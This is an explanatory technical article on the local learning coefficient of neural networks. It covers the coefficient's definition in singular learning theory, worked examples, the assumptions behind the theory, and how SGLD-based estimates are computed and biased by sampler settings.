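# How reliable are estimates of the local learning coefficient in neural networks?

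## What the local learning coefficient is

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It reflects how many slightly different weight settings would do almost as well, and how fast that set shrinks as the standard for "almost" tightens. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weights give the same predictions. Watanabe's coefficient described a whole class of models, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined a version for a single trained network and proposed a way to estimate it. Researchers now use the estimates as a measure of a network's complexity and track them during training to see when the network reorganises.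 The true value is unknown for nearly every network of practical interest, so these uses depend on how good the estimates are.

A network with d weights is a point w in d-dimensional space, and the loss gives each point a number, the average error of the network's predictions. The population loss L(w) averages over the true distribution of the data, the empirical loss L_n(w) over a dataset of n examples. Suppose training has come to rest at a local minimum w* of the population loss. Draw a ball around w*, small enough that no point in it has a lower loss, and pick a small tolerance t. V(t) is the volume of the points in the ball whose loss lies within t of L(w*). As t goes to zero this volume follows a law:

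V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient at w*. It is always a positive rational number. The whole number m is the multiplicity. It is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. The constant c affects neither λ nor m.

Tightening the loss tolerance tenfold cuts the volume by a factor of about 10^λ. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many weights near the minimum still meet the tighter tolerance. Such a minimum is degenerate, meaning that along some directions or curves in weight space the loss does not change, or changes more slowly than quadratically.

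Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Specifying the low-loss region inside the ball takes log₂(volume of the ball / V(t)) bits. Halving the tolerance t adds log₂(V(t)/V(t/2)) bits, which approaches λ as t shrinks.

### Small cases worked by hand

The bowl-shaped loss L(w) = a₁w₁² + … + a_d·w_d² in d dimensions, with every aᵢ positive, has its minimum at the origin. The points with loss below t fill an ellipsoid whose half-width along axis i is √(t/aᵢ). Its volume is a constant times the product of the half-widths, so it is proportional to t^(d/2). Therefore λ = d/2, with each weight contributing one half. The steepness coefficients aᵢ affect only the constant c.

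If one weight has no effect on the loss, the low-loss region spans the full width of the ball in that direction, however small t becomes, and shrinks only in the other d−1 directions. The unused weight therefore lowers λ by one half, from d/2 to (d−1)/2.

A weight can affect the loss and still add less than 1/2 to λ. With L = w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, a loss below t confines w₁ to a range of about t^(1/2), and w₂ and w₃ to about t^(1/4) each. The volume scales as t^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4), so λ = 1, with each quartic weight adding 1/4. If the loss were quadratic in all three weights, λ would be 3/2.

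Products behave differently from sums. Take L = w₁²·w₂⁴ on the square where both weights run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero along both axes, so the minima form a cross. For a given w₂, the loss is below t when |w₁| < √t/w₂², or for every w₁ in the square if |w₂| < t^(1/4). Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8t^(1/4) − 4t^(1/2). The first term dominates for small t, so λ is its exponent, 1/4. At t = 0.0001, the low-loss region covers 19% of the square, compared with 0.008% for the bowl w₁² + w₂².

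The same integral for w₁²·w₂² gives 4√t + 2√t·log(1/t), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because both weights give the smallest exponent.

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, lists the general rules behind these answers. If the loss is a sum of parts that use separate weights, their coefficients add. If it is a product of such parts, it takes the smallest of their coefficients. These rules are enough to find λ for a small neural network in Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, which has three weights and whose loss exceeds its minimum by (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Replacing c with the coordinate c′ = ab + c turns this expression into c′² + a²b⁴. The first term contributes 1/2 and the second 1/4, so λ = 3/4, which is half of what three independent weights would give.

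Watanabe reaches the same value by a method that works, in principle, for every analytic loss. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that there are coordinates u in which the loss on each patch is a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d), and the change of coordinates scales volumes by a factor proportional to |u₁^(h₁)⋯u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ+1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain this minimum. For the two-dimensional bowl, polar coordinates are enough. The loss is r² and the area element is r·dr, so λ = (1+1)/2 = 1. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold.

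Finding the right coordinates is usually infeasible, so exact values are known for only a few families of models. The most useful family for testing is deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, gave the first algorithm that computes λ for any polynomial in two variables. They applied it to networks with polynomial activations and repeated weights, and found that λ can fall as layers are added. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proved that at certain well-behaved points of polynomial networks, λ = (d − s)/2, where d is the number of parameters and s is the dimension of the network's symmetry group. Each continuous symmetry therefore lowers λ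 by one half, just as an unused weight does. These methods don't extend to a transformer with millions of weights, so one has to estimate its λ by sampling weights near w* and recording how far the loss rises.

### Why parameter count and curvature mislead

Classical statistics works with regular models, in which different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This matrix records how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. In a regular model, the optimum looks like the bowl above, and λ is half the parameter count d. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. Watanabe notes that λ is strictly less than d/2 if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has determinant zero at an optimum. The parameter count gives only an upper bound on λ,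 which is the same for every minimum of a given network.

Earlier work distinguished minima by their flatness, computed from the Hessian. The usual method, the Laplace approximation, replaces the loss near the minimum with its best-fitting quadratic and measures flatness by the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. If the second derivative is zero in even one direction, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) therefore rejected both the approximation and any division by the determinant for neural networks in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. When the zero comes from an unused weight, deleting that weight fixes the formula. This doesn't work when the loss is quartic in some direction, because the weight is in use even though the second derivative is zero.

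Other summaries of the Hessian lose information too. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, point out that its trace and largest eigenvalues measure steepness and ignore the degenerate directions. Its rank does reflect how many directions are degenerate, but doesn't distinguish a quartic direction from a completely flat one. The two-weight cases illustrate this.

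| Loss near the origin | Rank of the Hessian at the origin | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ unused) | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²·w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/4 |

λ does not depend on curvature. Multiplying the loss of a bowl by a million makes the minimum much sharper but leaves λ unchanged. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against the common picture of λ as the breadth of a basin. Breadth does affect the volume at any fixed tolerance, which some researchers want to know. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a method for measuring that volume directly. Volume and λ are different quantities, and two networks can rank in a different order by volume than by λ.

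One advantage of the exponent over the volume is that it does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the network. Suppose we change coordinates by a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Within a small ball, this multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. The new volume lies between c₁·V(t) and c₂·V(t) for every t, so it shrinks at the same rate and λ is unchanged. The volume itself can change enormously. For example, expressing each of 100 weights in units ten times smaller multiplies it by 10^100.

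This matters because different weights can give a network the same predictions. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. Measures based on the Hessian change under this rescaling, which Lau and colleagues consider a flaw. However, λ is guaranteed to stay the same only if the change of coordinates has a smooth inverse. For example, substituting w = u³ turns the loss w² into u⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6, because the inverse, a cube root, is not smooth at zero.

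### The free-energy formula

The volume law explains what λ is. Its importance in statistics comes from a second formula, about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, in proportion to φ(w)·exp(−n·L_n(w)), where φ is the prior, the weighting chosen before any data arrive. Add up this quantity over the ball around w* and take minus the logarithm of the total. The result, F, is the local free energy, and the lower it is, the more of the learner's probability sits in that ball. Watanabe's formula, in the local form that Lau and colleagues derive, is

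F = n·L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

The first term measures fit and is the loss at the minimum multiplied by n, the number of examples. The second is a penalty that increases with λ but grows only logarithmically with n. The third is a small correction that applies when m exceeds 1. The last term contains everything that stays bounded as n grows, including the effect of the prior and, if the minimum is a bowl, the effect of its curvature.

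A rough argument shows where the second and third terms come from. With n examples, the factor exp(−n·L_n) becomes small once the loss exceeds its minimum by much more than 1/n, so the weights that still have appreciable probability are roughly those within tolerance t = 1/n. Their volume is V(1/n), or about c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models since 1978. The word "learning" in the name fits because, in Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner's expected error exceeds the lowest error the model can achieve by about λ/n.

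Which of two minima is more probable can therefore change as the number of examples n grows. Suppose one has loss 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has loss 0.49 and λ = 30. The second has an advantage of 0.01n from its better fit and a penalty of 20 log n from its higher coefficient. Up to about 19,800 examples, the penalty is larger and the first minimum holds most of the probability. Beyond that the second does, and the switch is abrupt. Watanabe describes learning in singular models as a series of such jumps between regions of weight space, and warns that they make it hard to diagnose whether a learning process has gone wrong. When two solutions have equal loss, the one with lower λ is more probable, to leading order. *Patterning* (2026) uses Watanabe's term for this preference, internal model selection.

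All of this is proved for Bayesian learning. Ordinary training follows gradients downhill from one starting point and does not sample from a Bayesian posterior. Hoogland and colleagues use the jumps as an analogy for stages in training, and say that the general connection between the two is not yet understood.

### One minimum or the whole landscape

Watanabe's original, global coefficient uses the whole weight space instead of the ball and measures the volume of weights whose loss is within t of the lowest loss anywhere. As t shrinks, regions with larger exponents lose volume faster, until the most degenerate region accounts for nearly all the remaining volume. The global coefficient is therefore the smallest local coefficient among the global minima. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) develops this result in detail. A local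 minimum with a higher loss also has a local coefficient, but it does not affect the global one.

The loss (w₁ − 1)²·(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ is zero at the origin and along the line w₁ = 1. Near the origin it grows as the eighth power of the distance, so the area where the loss is below t scales as t^(1/4), giving λ = 1/4. Near the line it grows quadratically with distance from the line, giving λ = 1/2. The global coefficient is 1/4, which is wrong for a network whose weights lie on the line.

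The size of the ball matters for the same reason. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that a larger ball cannot raise λ, but it can lower it by including a more degenerate point. With the loss w₁²·w₂⁴, a ball of radius 0.1 around the point (0, 0.5) gives 1/2, while a ball of radius 0.6 reaches the line w₂ = 0 and gives 1/4. The definition avoids this ambiguity by using a small enough ball. An estimate made by sampling has no such sharp boundary, so the researcher has to choose how far the sampler can move from the point.

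### What the theory assumes

The loss has to be a negative log likelihood (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data), and the examples have to be independent draws from one distribution. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and squared error both have this form. But a language model trains on many overlapping stretches of the same text, which are not independent. Hoogland and colleagues compared the two kinds of loss on a small transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. The estimates were in the same order, and their values hardly differed except at the last checkpoint.

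The point w* must be a local minimum of the population loss. A network in the middle of training is not at one, and even a fully trained network has at best minimised the empirical loss.

The log likelihood must also be analytic in the weights, meaning that it equals its power series around every point, because Hironaka's theorem requires this. A ReLU is not analytic because it has a corner at zero. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and according to Lau and colleagues, most can be relaxed case by case.

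The last condition, relatively finite variance, is the least familiar and perhaps the most troublesome. It concerns the difference, on each example, between the log likelihood at the optimum and at some other weights. The average of this difference is the excess loss. The condition requires the mean square of the difference to be at most a fixed multiple of its average, so that the spread shrinks to zero along with the average near the optimum. This holds if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly or is regular at its optimum. Otherwise, Watanabe remarks, it fails in general. A neural network trained on real text or images very likely fits neither case, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

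*Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) works out a small example of the failure. The data are points scattered around the origin of a plane, and the model's centre must lie on a curve whose closest point to the origin is at distance 1. Moving the centre a small distance a along the curve from the best position raises the loss by only a⁴/2, but changes the predictions for individual points by an amount of order a. Sampling noise therefore outweighs the rise in loss when a is small, and the terms that describe learning shrink as n^(−2/3) instead of the usual 1/n. The volume exponent still exists and equals 1/4, but it loses the link to learning that makes it useful.

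The coefficient describes what happens as t goes to zero, but every measurement uses some finite t. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.000001·w² has a true coefficient of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to w = 0. This happens only for t below about 10^(−12), and measurements at larger t would give about 1/4.

The essay *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* argues that real networks behave this way. Its example is a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, one input and a smooth activation, learning the function that is zero everywhere. The loss splits into a sum of squares whose typical sizes fall off exponentially. At a given tolerance t, only the larger terms constrain the weights. As t shrinks, more terms do, so the apparent exponent keeps rising. In the author's calculation it would level off only at astronomically large amounts of data, and a sampling experiment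 agreed with the predicted rise. The essay first put the true coefficient at 64. A reader objected that it is far lower, and the author agreed but maintained that no realistic dataset is large enough to reach the limit. The estimate still describes the landscape at one scale, but the essay's argument weakens the inference from that estimate to the λ of the theorems.

Researchers put up with these difficulties because a reliable LLC estimate could reveal structure forming inside a network that nobody knew to look for. Most other methods require knowing the structure beforehand. For example, before anyone could track induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, somebody had to discover them and design a score for them. Estimating the LLC takes only the weights, the loss and some data. If the estimate follows the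 true geometry, a change in it could reveal that a network is reorganising even when the loss barely changes. But the estimate can also change because the sampler has not settled or has drifted into a neighbouring valley.

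## How the coefficient is estimated

The volume law suggests a direct way to measure λ. Draw points at random from the ball around w*, count the fraction whose loss lies within t of L(w*), and see how fast the fraction falls as t shrinks. This works for two weights but not for a network. If λ is 100, each tenfold cut in t divides the fraction by 10^100, and random draws will never land in the low-loss region. The usual estimator avoids measuring volumes. A sampler moves the weights at random near w*, with a preference for low loss, and the researcher records how far the loss rises on average:

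λ̂ = nβ · (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

The factor nβ, called the effective sample size, sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. Lau and colleagues derived this formula from the free energy in several steps, each of which replaces something exact with a computable approximation. Only some of these approximations are justified by proofs.

### From the free energy to an average loss

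Dropping the smaller terms of the free-energy formula and solving for λ gives

λ ≈ (F − n·L_n(w*)) / log n

The dropped terms include a constant, so the error shrinks only about as fast as 1/log n. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so a constant of 14 would still change the estimate by about one.

F cannot be computed directly, because it is the logarithm of an integral over every weight in the network and a sampler supplies only averages over the posterior. Watanabe found an average that can be used instead. The tempered posterior gives each w a probability proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nβ·L_n(w)). The inverse temperature β sets how much the data count. At β = 0 only the prior matters, and β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Let F(β) be minus the logarithm of the integral of this quantity over all w. Then F(0) = 0, because the prior integrates to one, and F(1) is the free energy F. The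 derivative of F(β) is the average of n·L_n(w) under the tempered posterior, so F equals the integral of that average from β = 0 to β = 1. The average falls steadily as β rises, so it equals F at exactly one inverse temperature, β*.

Computing the integral would require sampling at many values of β. Sampling at β* alone would be enough, but β* depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe proved that β*·log n tends to 1 as n grows, so he proposed using β = 1/log n. The average of n·L_n at this β is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). Replacing F with the WBIC gives the estimator, since dividing by log n is the same as multiplying by β.

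The average rise in loss depends on λ because λ determines how the volume of low-loss weights grows. The volume with excess loss below t grows as t^λ (taking m = 1), so the volume with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβt). The excess loss of a sampled point therefore has a gamma distribution, with density proportional to t^(λ−1)·exp(−nβt) and mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. In a bowl with d weights, each direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss however steep it is, because samples spread less along steeper directions. The total is d/(2nβ), so λ = d/2.

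This calculation ignores the difference between the population loss and the empirical loss. Watanabe's theorem includes it. At β = 1/log n, and with w* the true minimum, it implies

λ̂ = λ + U·√(λ/(2 log n)) + terms of order 1/log n

U is a random variable that depends on which examples are in the dataset. Its mean is zero, so the estimator is asymptotically unbiased. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the variance of U is below 1 and the variance of λ̂ is at most about λ/(2 log n). For λ = 100 and a million examples, the standard deviation is at most about 1.9. Longer sampling cannot reduce this spread, because it comes from the data. If the model cannot represent the true distribution, the expansion still holds under the condition of relatively finite variance, but the variance of U is no longer guaranteed to be below 1. It is uncertain whether networks trained on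 real data meet that condition.

The random term also explains why β has to be small. Its size is proportional to √β, so at β = 1 it would not shrink however large the dataset became. But β need not be exactly 1/log n, because the theorem holds for β₀/log n with any positive constant β₀. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) uses this point to defend the common practice of choosing a temperature at which the sampler behaves better. When β₀ is not 1, the average loss no longer approximates the free energy, but the rise in loss scales as 1/β, so its product with nβ still tends to λ.

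The estimate converges more slowly when the multiplicity m is above 1. For the earlier example w₁²·w₂², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, perfect sampling from the population loss at nβ = 10,000 would give an estimate of about 0.41. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, corrects for the multiplicity before using this loss as a test case. This correction isn't possible for a real network, because m is unknown.

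### Staying near one minimum

WBIC averages over the whole weight space, so it leads to the global coefficient. To get a local one, the sampler has to stay near w*. A ball with a hard edge is awkward for a sampler that follows gradients, so Lau and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian centred on w*. The sampler's target becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

where ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from w*. The localisation strength γ works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the weights back.

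Lau and colleagues show that the average loss under the new target still matches the free energy of the Gaussian-weighted region to leading order. But the coefficient in that expansion belongs to the Gaussian-weighted problem, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that it equals λ under conditions on γ that they leave to future work. Their experimental results are consistent with the conjecture.

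The Gaussian term cannot keep the sampler near w* for every γ. A Gaussian is positive everywhere, so it makes distant points less likely without ruling them out. If there is a lower minimum some distance away, the penalty for going there is fixed, while the advantage in fit grows in proportion to nβ. With enough data, the advantage exceeds the penalty and the average no longer describes w*. Cai therefore lists concentration in the intended region as a separate requirement. A short run of the sampler may never reach the distant minimum, in which case the estimate is local only because the sampler has not converged to its stated target.

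The estimate can also be too low if the quadratic penalty that keeps samples near the trained weights is too strong. With the loss w⁴, the tempered posterior without the penalty has a width of about (nβ)^(−1/4), while the penalty allows a width of about γ^(−1/2), where γ is its strength. Unless γ grows more slowly than √(nβ), the penalty limits the spread and the estimate falls below the true value of 1/4. The largest suitable γ therefore depends on how degenerate the minimum is, which is what the estimate is meant to measure.

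A hard boundary would remove the difficulty in principle. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that the estimator converges to the coefficient of a chosen neighbourhood if the samples are independent draws from the tempered posterior restricted to that neighbourhood. The number of draws must go to infinity first, and then n. Practical estimates use a Gaussian and a random walk, but the proof uses neither.

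### Using the same data twice

The exact minimum of the population loss, w*, is unknown, so researchers use the trained weights ŵ instead. If the estimate also uses the training set, L_n(ŵ) is lower than L_n(w*), because training has fitted ŵ partly to noise in those examples. Subtracting L_n(ŵ) instead of L_n(w*) raises λ̂ by n·(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ))/log n.

Watanabe notes that n·(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ)) stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model that can represent the truth, this difference averages d/2, and replacing w* with ŵ does no harm because a separate theorem gives WBIC directly in terms of ŵ. In singular models the difference is much larger than d/2, and he advises against the substitution when evaluating them. Dividing by log n removes the effect in the limit, but log n is small for any real dataset. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution loses something, but they saw no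 adverse effect in deep linear networks, where they could compare estimates at a true minimum with estimates at a trained one.

If ŵ is an exact minimum of the empirical loss and the samples stay in a region where the loss is never lower than at ŵ, the estimate λ̂ must be positive. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that stochastic optimisers do not reliably reach exact minima, so estimates can be negative even though the true coefficient never is.

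### Replacing exact sampling with SGLD

Nobody can draw independent samples from this posterior for a large network. Langevin dynamics produces approximate ones with a random walk. Each step moves the weights a little way up the gradient of log p(w) and adds Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls towards low loss, the noise pushes away, and with very small steps the points visited eventually follow p(w). Each step needs the gradient over the whole dataset, however, which is too slow for large datasets. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, computes it on a small batch instead. The update is

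Δw = (ε/2)·[−nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

L_B is the average loss on the current batch, and ∇L_B is its gradient. The second term in the brackets is the pull of the spring. The noise is an independent Gaussian number for each weight, with mean zero and variance ε. The step size ε sets both the drift, which is proportional to ε, and the typical size of the noise, which is proportional to √ε. Without the noise and the spring, this would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent with learning rate εnβ/2.

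The walk introduces error because steps of finite size do not follow p(w) exactly, and because the batch gradient adds randomness that the update does not account for. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, say that switching to batches gives up the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the sampler behind SGLD-based estimates is not guaranteed to converge.

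Furman and Lau tested how much the batches matter by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses the full gradient and accepts or rejects each proposed step by a rule that removes the error from finite steps. Their network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and ten outputs, or about 800 weights. They drew the weights at random, used the network to label the data so that the data followed the model exactly, and estimated the coefficient at those weights. The two methods agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000, and SGLD took far less computation on the larger ones. The agreement is good evidence that batch noise caused little error in a small network, but weaker evidence that either estimate was right. Both chains started at the same point and used the same step size of 0.00001, so they could also have agreed because both had moved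 too little.

### The algorithm line by line

The last replacement saves computing time. Calculating L_n exactly at every sampled point would take a pass through the whole dataset at each step, so Lau and colleagues estimate it with the batch loss that SGLD already computes to get its gradient. This estimate is unbiased if the batch is a fresh random draw, because the algorithm computes the loss before using the batch to update the weights. The researcher supplies w*, the dataset, γ, ε, the batch size and the number of steps, and the algorithm runs as follows.

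1. Set β = 1/log n, set the current weights w equal to w*, and start an empty list.
2. Draw a batch, run the network on it with the current weights, and add the average log likelihood (minus the batch loss) to the list.
3. Draw one noise value with variance ε for each weight.
4. Compute Δw from the batch gradient, the spring and the noise, and add it to w.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps.
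6. Average the list and multiply by −n. This is the estimate of WBIC.
7. Compute the loss at w* over the whole dataset and multiply it by n.
8. Subtract the result of step 7 from that of step 6, divide by log n, and return the answer as λ̂.

The computer stores only w, w* and one number per step, rather than every sampled set of weights, and each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. The average in the formula includes the start of the chain, where w is still close to w* and the loss has hardly risen. This biases the estimate downwards, so Lau and colleagues discard the early steps, called the burn-in, in their experiments. Later work changes some details. For example, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) keeps the same formula and spring for transformers but uses a preconditioned sampler, which rescales the steps separately for each weight.

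The estimate depends on very small differences in loss. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the multiplier nβ is about 72,400. If the loss is 2.300 at w* and averages 2.304 over the chain, λ̂ is 290. An error of 0.001 in the average would change λ̂ by 72, and batch noise can easily cause errors about that large. Suppose the recorded losses vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average of 1,000 independent losses then has a standard error of 0.00063, or about 46 in λ̂. In practice, Lau and colleagues shuffle the dataset once and go through it in order instead of drawing fresh batches. Each example then counts once per complete pass, so much of this noise cancels. The drawback is that from the second pass onwards, each batch has already influenced the weights at which its loss is recorded.

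### How it differs from a flatness measure

In everyday terms, the procedure perturbs a network's weights and sees how much worse the network gets. Researchers had done this before. PAC-Bayes theory bounds a network's error on new data using the performance of randomly perturbed copies, and it has inspired flatness measures of the form

average of L_n(w) over w drawn from q − L_n(w*)

where q is usually a Gaussian centred on w* with the same variance σ² for every weight. Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator has this form too, apart from the factor nβ and the choice of q.

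The choice of q makes a large difference. With equal Gaussian noise on every weight, the average rise in loss is approximately σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, so steep directions contribute most of it. For the loss w₁² + 100·w₂², the rise is 101σ², and changing the 100 to 10,000 increases it to 10,001σ². The LLC estimator instead draws its perturbations from the tempered posterior, which is narrow in steep directions and wide in shallow ones. If we ignore the spring, the estimate is 1 for both losses. The posterior also follows curved valleys and crossings, which a Gaussian cannot.

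This advantage disappears if γ is too large. The spring then determines the spread in every direction, so the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ for each weight. The estimate becomes nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian, which is a PAC-Bayes flatness measure. A published LLC estimate can therefore be anything from a measure of degeneracy to a measure of curvature, depending on how it was tuned.

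### Other estimators

The idea of temperature in singular learning theory comes from physics, and the analogy suggests other ways to estimate λ. If the loss is an energy and 1/(nβ) is a temperature, the average energy exceeds the energy at w* by λ times the temperature. Furman and Lau note that λ is then the specific heat at low temperature, which is how much the average energy rises per unit of temperature. One can estimate it from the average energy at two temperatures, or from the size of the energy's random fluctuations at one temperature. Neither method requires the loss at w*.

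The two-temperature version estimates λ by dividing the difference between the averages of n·L_n at β₁ and β₂ by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. Watanabe proved that this estimate converges to λ. It normally takes two sampling runs, although he gave a way to approximate the second average by reweighting samples from the first run.

Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed estimating λ from the variance of the sampled losses. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the sample variance by (nβ)² gives an estimate of λ. Imai proved that this estimator converges to λ and that its error is asymptotically normal. He compared the methods on a mixture of two normal distributions, which has three parameters and a true coefficient of 0.75, running 1,000 simulations for each sample size. The table gives the mean estimate, with the standard deviation in brackets.

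| Method | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the loss | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.764 (0.139) |
| Variance, averaged over 100 datasets | 0.835 (0.013) | 0.763 (0.013) |
| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 2/log n | 0.863 (0.154) | 0.777 (0.137) |
| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 1.1/log n | 0.841 (1.023) | 0.798 (0.887) |
| The same two, with reweighting | 1.544 (0.951) | 1.430 (0.833) |

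Using two temperatures close together gives a very noisy estimate, because the method divides one small difference by another. Reweighting also adds a large bias. Averaging over many datasets removes most of the noise from the variance method but not its bias, which falls only with larger datasets. Imai also tested the variance method on reduced-rank regression, in effect a small two-layer linear network, and its estimates were within 0.35 of true coefficients between 5.5 and 17.5. His other test models, binomial mixtures, had at most seven parameters.

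Imai computed the loss on all the data at every sample. When the loss is computed on batches instead, the variance of the recorded losses includes batch noise, which is then multiplied by (nβ)². Cai evaluates each retained point on several fresh batches, estimates the noise from their disagreement, and subtracts it. This gives an unbiased estimate of how much the true loss varied along the sampler's path, whether or not the sampler had converged. Equating that variation with λ still requires convergence and the other assumptions. In small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at one checkpoint. The correction requires several extra evaluations at every retained point.

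The coefficient can also be estimated by optimisation instead of sampling. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) approximates the tempered posterior with a simpler distribution, in which every parameter varies independently, and averages the loss over that distribution. The resulting coefficient equals λ when the minima form a smooth surface. It may differ from λ when branches of minima cross, as they do for w₁²·w₂⁴, because the simpler distribution cannot reproduce the crossing. Crossings are one of the main reasons for preferring λ to simpler measures, so this is a serious limitation for neural networks.

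A 2025 method removes the need to choose β. It uses a different quantity from Watanabe's theory that is also called the empirical loss, and it had lower variance and mean squared error than earlier estimators in numerical experiments. The SGLD estimator remains the standard choice for large networks, though. Furman and Lau ran it on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, over 100,000 times as many as in the network on which MALA was computationally feasible for them.

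## How the sampling settings change the answer

To run SGLD, a researcher must choose a step size ε, a localisation strength γ, an effective sample size nβ, and the lengths of the chain and its burn-in. The estimate λ̂ depends on all of these settings, although the definition of λ includes none of them. For a quadratic bowl, an exact formula describes this dependence and shows what errors to expect from a given choice.

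### One direction of a bowl

Suppose that moving a distance x from w* along some direction raises the loss by hx²/2, where h is the curvature. However small h is, this direction contributes 1/2 to λ. In the sampler, the loss and the spring together pull x back towards zero with stiffness K = nβh + γ. One SGLD step changes x to

(1 − εK/2)·x + noise of variance ε

If x has variance v before the step, it has variance (1 − εK/2)²·v + ε afterwards. The chain starts at w*, where v is zero, and v grows towards the value that a step leaves unchanged, which is 1/(K·(1 − εK/4)). The average rise in loss is hv/2, and the estimator multiplies it by nβ. After t steps, the direction therefore contributes

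½ · (nβh/K) · 1/(1 − εK/4) · (1 − e^(−εKt))

The exponential approximates the exact term, (1 − εK/2)^(2t), when steps are small. In a bowl with many dimensions, the noise and the spring are the same in every direction, so each principal axis behaves independently and the estimate is the sum of the axes' contributions.

The factor nβh/K is the effect of the spring. It is always below 1 and equals one half when h = γ/(nβ). Directions shallower than that count for less than half of what they should, and either a higher γ or a lower nβ raises the threshold. The factor 1 − e^(−εKt) is the effect of stopping after t steps, and it also lowers the estimate. The factor 1/(1 − εK/4) comes from the finite step size and raises the estimate, by 11% at εK = 0.4 and by 100% at εK = 2. It becomes infinite at εK = 4, where each step carries the weights past the minimum to a point equally far on the other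 side, and the chain diverges.

It is easy to notice when a chain diverges, but a chain that is too short or held too close to its starting point can look normal. Unnoticed errors are therefore more likely to make λ̂ too low than too high.

A short chain acts much like a strong spring. A direction too shallow to have settled contributes about ½·nβh·εt to the estimate, while one that has settled under a dominant spring contributes about ½·nβh/γ. A chain of t steps restricts the weights about as much as a spring of strength 1/(εt), so lowering γ far below that value changes the estimate very little.

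No single step size suits every direction. If a researcher accepts 10% inflation in the steepest direction, εK is 0.36 there. A direction with a thousandth of that curvature then needs about 6,300 steps to reach 90% of its proper contribution, assuming the spring is negligible. Preconditioned samplers are designed to avoid this problem.

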